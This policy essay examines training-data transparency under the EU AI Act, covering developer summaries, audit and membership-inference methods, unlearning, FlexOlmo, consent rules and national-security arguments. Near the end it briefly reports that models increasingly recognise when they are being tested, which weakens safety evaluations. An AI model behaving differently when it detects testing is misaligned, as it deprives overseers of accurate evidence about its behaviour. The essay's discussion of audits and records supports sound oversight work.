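The prospect of fines seems to have mattered more than the duty to publish a training-data summary. By March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summary in the required form, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began.

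The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, has tried to find every public summary. It had found 39 by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80, and summaries are apparently missing for another 46 models.

The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) with Adobe's (2026) summary for its video generator, Firefly Video Model 2. Adobe reports using licensed, specially filmed, public-domain, openly licensed and synthetic material, so its model comes closest of the three to meeting a consent rule.

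| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Firefly Video Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 10 trillion tokens of text | Over 10 trillion tokens of text | Over 1 billion images, and 10,000 to 1 million hours of video |
| Licences from rightholders | "Other"; no partner named | Yes; no licensor named | Yes; no licensor named |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent and research repositories | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com and .org | None |
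| Source of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and unnamed specialised models | Unnamed models | Firefly Image Model 5, and unnamed models of Adobe's and its suppliers' |

Developers are asked to list domain names in the template, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists any. AIAL found in August that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Most also mentioned Common Crawl without saying which snapshot, so nobody could look up the pages it contained.

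Anthropic discloses that some of its text came from "acquired physical texts", which presumably means books it bought and scanned. OpenAI answered "Other", explaining that its partnerships may include rights to display content or use private archives, and that it does not seek partnerships solely for publicly available data. This fits Sag's view that developers' deals with publishers are seldom only about permission to train.

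The summaries are of little use to a safety researcher. None of the three shows whether the developer removed papers on dangerous viruses, and the template does not require developers to disclose this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) similarly criticizes AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to say whether their datasets include copyrighted or licensed material, because such a general answer is of little use to creators.

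### Licensed text is the hardest to see

The Commission asks for less information about licensed data than about scraped data because rightholders who signed licensing contracts already know what they sold. This makes sense for protecting copyright, but it leaves out everyone else with an interest in the data. If a consent rule took effect and the disclosure template stayed the same, the public would know less about much of the training text, because it would move from the category with the most disclosure to the one with the least.

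AIAL's *Adobe Firefly* rates Adobe's earlier training-data summary, from November 2025, as much less transparent about private data than about scraped data. The section on private data scores under 17 out of 100 for transparency, and the section on scraped data scores 78.

Developers who publish their training text do much better. These are some of AIAL's grades:

| Model | Main training material | Transparency | Usefulness |
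|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias's Baguettotron and Monad | Published synthetic text | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Public datasets, filtered for opt-outs | A | A+ |
| Adobe Firefly | Mostly private licensed images | C+ | B+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | Web, private and synthetic data | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web, private and synthetic data | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Mostly synthetic text, unpublished | D | F |

These grades measure the quality of the summaries, not the safety of the models. But publishing the data itself can improve safety directly, because outsiders can then check it, which they can't do with a private dataset. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory checked LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. He found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, withdrew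 it and released a cleaned version the next year.

Van Oort and colleagues publish the openly licensed part of GPT-NL's training data in full, but release only descriptions of the specially licensed part, which includes news archives. A publisher that sells its archive has good reason not to let anyone download it, but it could still let accredited auditors read it under a confidentiality agreement. A consent rule would need to require licensing contracts to allow this, because neither party has much reason to ask for it.

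### Would developers disclose more if they had permission?

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that fear of lawsuits, especially over copyright, discourages developers from revealing what they trained on. This makes it harder for independent researchers to study a system's risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of capability and no longer covers copyright, but it still treats developers' secrecy about training data as an obstacle for auditors.

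A consent rule would remove much of the fear of copyright suits, since a developer with a valid licence has little to lose by admitting that it used a work. This is probably the best oversight argument for the rule. However, a final court ruling that training is lawful without permission would remove the same fear. Developers would still want to hide good sources from competitors. Adobe and GPT-NL face little risk of copyright suits, yet both keep their licensed data private.

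Because developers keep their training data secret, many creators don't know whether their work was used. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British survey of artists in which 22% said developers had used their work for training and 63% were unsure. Under a consent rule, owners who signed licences themselves would at least know, but reporters and commenters whose publishers or platforms signed for them still might not.

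### What an auditor could check

Opponents of disclosure laws say developers cannot list works whose owners they don't know. California's AB 412 would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they used. In a Techdirt article, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that compliance is practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of works. He also expects the law to entrench the largest companies.

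A consent rule avoids part of this difficulty. A developer would include only works it had permission to use, so a record would exist before training began. An auditor could then check a random sample. If 1% of the documents lacked permission, a sample of 300 would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no such documents. A clean sample of 300 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the share without permission was below 1%.

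Sampling is much worse at finding rare but dangerous text. If one document in a million explained how to make a pathogen more infectious, an auditor would need to read about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one. Searching the whole dataset, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their biology filter, would work better. The auditor would need access to the text, but it wouldn't matter whether the text was licensed.

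To be useful, the record would also have to list each document with its source, date, licence and digital fingerprint. One contract can cover a newspaper's entire archive, so a list of contracts would not identify the article behind a false claim. An auditor would still have to look for false licences, such as those Comma's developers found, where people had licensed work that wasn't theirs.

With such a record, a regulator who learned that a medical handbook contained a wrong dosage could find every model trained on it and ask the developers to test them. Tracing a model's mistake back to its cause is harder. OLMoTrace, a tool released in 2025 by the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), searches trillions of training tokens within seconds for passages that match a model's answer word for word. Ai2 can offer the tool to the public because it publishes the training data of its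 OLMo models. A match suggests where the wording came from, but the model may have learned the claim elsewhere, and if it has reworded the claim, the search may find no match.

Synthetic data makes tracing even harder. If a teacher model read the handbook and then wrote a textbook with the same wrong dosage, the student's records would lead only to the textbook and the teacher. The EU template asks for the teacher's name, which helps if the teacher has a good summary of its own. Anthropic's summary does not name the teacher models.

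An auditor must also confirm that the developer used the dataset it hands over. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model during training, along with a log of the text used between them. The auditor repeats short stretches of training and checks whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the text it was just trained on. This can expose large lies about the data but might miss a small secret addition. The auditor also needs access to the model and its data, which few developers now grant to outsiders.

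### Testing a model for a particular text

Without access to the data, an author can only test the model. Most such tests check how well the model predicts a text, because models tend to predict text better if they have trained on it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tried several of these tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public. In most settings, the tests did barely better than guessing.

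This happens partly because a large model reads most documents only once or a few times, so each has only a slight effect on it. Unseen documents also share quotations and stock phrases with seen ones. Some earlier tests seemed to work because the unseen documents were newer and the tests detected the difference in date.

It is also hard for an author to prove that a model was trained on their text. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that a test for this is convincing only if its rate of false accusations is known. To measure that rate, the author would need an otherwise identical model trained without the text, which they do not have.

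They accept two kinds of evidence: a long passage that the model reproduces word for word and could hardly have composed by chance, and a planted string. To plant one, an author generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it on her website. If a model later assigns that string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the chance of that result without training on the string is one in 1,000. However, a developer's filters may delete the string, and a string that appears only once may have no measurable effect on the model.

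Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *1984*, but had not memorised most of the other books they tested to the same extent. A model's failure to recite a book therefore doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

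None of these tests can check a whole dataset for consent. They might detect that a developer used a famous novel without a licence, but would mostly miss the use of an obscure blog. A teacher model that reworded the text would remove both the exact passages and the planted strings. Enforcement would therefore depend on records, inspections and whistleblowers, for whom the AI Office has opened a reporting channel.

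### When an owner withdraws

An owner who withdraws consent may want the text removed from the dataset, from any model trained on it, and from later models trained on that model's output. Removing it from a dataset is easy in principle, but other people may hold copies. In June 2026, American publishers told Common Crawl to stop copying their sites and delete its archive (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Even if Common Crawl complied, developers who had already downloaded the archive would still have it.

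A trained model is harder to change. Training it again without the text reliably removes the text's influence, but takes weeks or months at frontier scale. Faster "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model, but they often hide information instead of erasing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger took models that had been through unlearning and retrained them on some of the removed facts. When tested on the other removed facts, the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy.

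Ai2 and its collaborators designed FlexOlmo, released in July 2025, to make removal possible. It works as follows:

1. Ai2 trains a model on public text and shares it with data owners.
2. Each owner copies part of the model and trains that copy, called an expert, on its own private text. The public part stays frozen, so the private text changes only the owner's expert.
3. The owners send back their experts, without the text.
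4. Ai2 joins the experts into one model, in which a small component called a router decides which experts process each token.

If an owner withdraws, Ai2 deletes its expert and the router's entry for it. Nothing else needs retraining.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FlexOlmo* with models of up to 37 billion parameters and seven private datasets, including news, creative writing and code. Across 31 tasks, the combined model outperformed the public one by an average of 41% in relative terms. Removing the news expert reduced performance on news tasks but had little effect on most others.

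The method removes all of an owner's data together, so it works much better for a newspaper than for one of its reporters. A blogger has too little text to train a useful expert, and building a model with thousands of experts would be a quite different engineering problem. FlexOlmo's public part was also trained on ordinary web text. Under a consent rule, using that text would require permission too, and its owners could not withdraw it as easily. Deleting an expert also doesn't remove synthetic text the model has already written.

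The same design might be more useful for safety than for copyright. A developer could confine detailed virology to one expert, leave that expert out of the public product, and give approved laboratories the full version. This would work only if the other experts' training data did not teach them the same facts, so the developer would still have to filter that data by content.

### Consent as a brake

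Some people would welcome a consent rule just because it might slow AI down. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months while experts developed shared safety rules. The case for delay is that AI capabilities improve faster than researchers learn to control them or governments learn to regulate them.

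A consent rule has a political advantage over a pause because authors and publishers already want one, for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. A legislator who doubts that AI could escape human control may still think that novelists should be asked before their books are used for training.

It is uncertain how long a consent rule would delay a developer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If the rule set a developer back as much as a tenfold cut in computing power would, a factor chosen only for illustration, the developer would make up the loss in roughly 27 months at that rate. Methods may improve at a different pace now, and more computing power may not make up for facts missing from the training text.

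The delay could also be much shorter. If drafters let developers train on synthetic text from existing models, the leading companies could avoid most of the rule's effect. The rule would also do little to slow reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. It would be hard to adjust if a government became more or less worried about AI, because the government could not make consent stricter by degrees and could not easily take back the rights it had given to authors.

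### Permissive countries and secret training

A developer facing a consent rule at home could train in a country with looser law, such as Japan or Singapore. Singapore's 2021 law allows copying for computational data analysis and does not let contracts override that permission. The EU anticipated such moves, and the AI Act's preamble says that developers who sell in the EU should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever they train. A consent rule could likewise apply based on where developers sell, although a regulator would find it hard to inspect records kept abroad.

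Such a rule would cover only models that go on sale. A developer could train a stronger model on unlicensed text, keep it in-house and use it for research, including work on the next model. The EU's training-summary requirement has the same gap, because it applies only when a model enters the market. This matters for safety because a model can cause harm before it is released, for example by helping to build a dangerous successor.

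Stricter rules could also lead developers to hide more about their data. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* cites the US Copyright Office's observation that people sometimes deliberately remove copyright information from datasets. It also describes *The New York Times*'s allegation that the search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers, disguised as an ordinary browser, after the newspaper blocked its declared one. A developer that hides its data to avoid liability may also hide it from safety researchers.

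### The national-security argument

Developers argue that a consent rule would give China the lead in AI. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that a year later, Ross Intelligence told the appeals court that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models.

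Both companies had a financial interest in the answer, but the concern has some basis. DeepSeek, for example, reported in 2024 that it had used e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, to train a model that reads images, and an American consent rule would not have stopped it from doing so.

The argument is weaker as a case against paying authors. A government that considered some models essential to defence could exempt them or impose a compulsory licence with a fixed fee, as India's committee proposed for all developers. The argument also assumes that the rule would greatly reduce capability. If the leading companies could buy or generate most of the data they need, they would lose little ground to China, but the rule would also barely slow them down. Supporters of delay and the companies that oppose them both assume a large effect, but nobody has measured it at frontier scale.

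Slowing AI development in only one country could also add to the pressure on companies there to cut corners on safety. An international agreement would avoid this, but governments that could agree on one would probably choose to limit dangerous systems directly.

### Rules aimed at dangerous capability

Article 55 of the AI Act already sets rules for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their developers must test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties depend on a model's capability or the computation used to train it, regardless of who owned the training text.

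Consent is a poor substitute for safety oversight. A small translation model trained on scraped recipes would break a consent rule, while a model that could plan a cyberattack would comply if its developer had licensed every programming manual. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 addressed the danger much more directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

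Direct rules also have serious weaknesses. Uuk describes an open letter warning EU leaders that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Tests can also mislead because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

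Training records would help with that last problem, since a model cannot change what its developer trained it on. An inspector could use them to check whether the developer had removed dangerous biology before pretraining, regardless of how the finished model behaves in a test. But lawmakers can require those records, and access to the text they describe, without requiring consent. If developers had to keep a searchable list of every training document and open it to accredited auditors, overseers would get most of what they would expect from a consent rule. The list would also cover scraped and synthetic text, and developers would not have to find millions of authors first.
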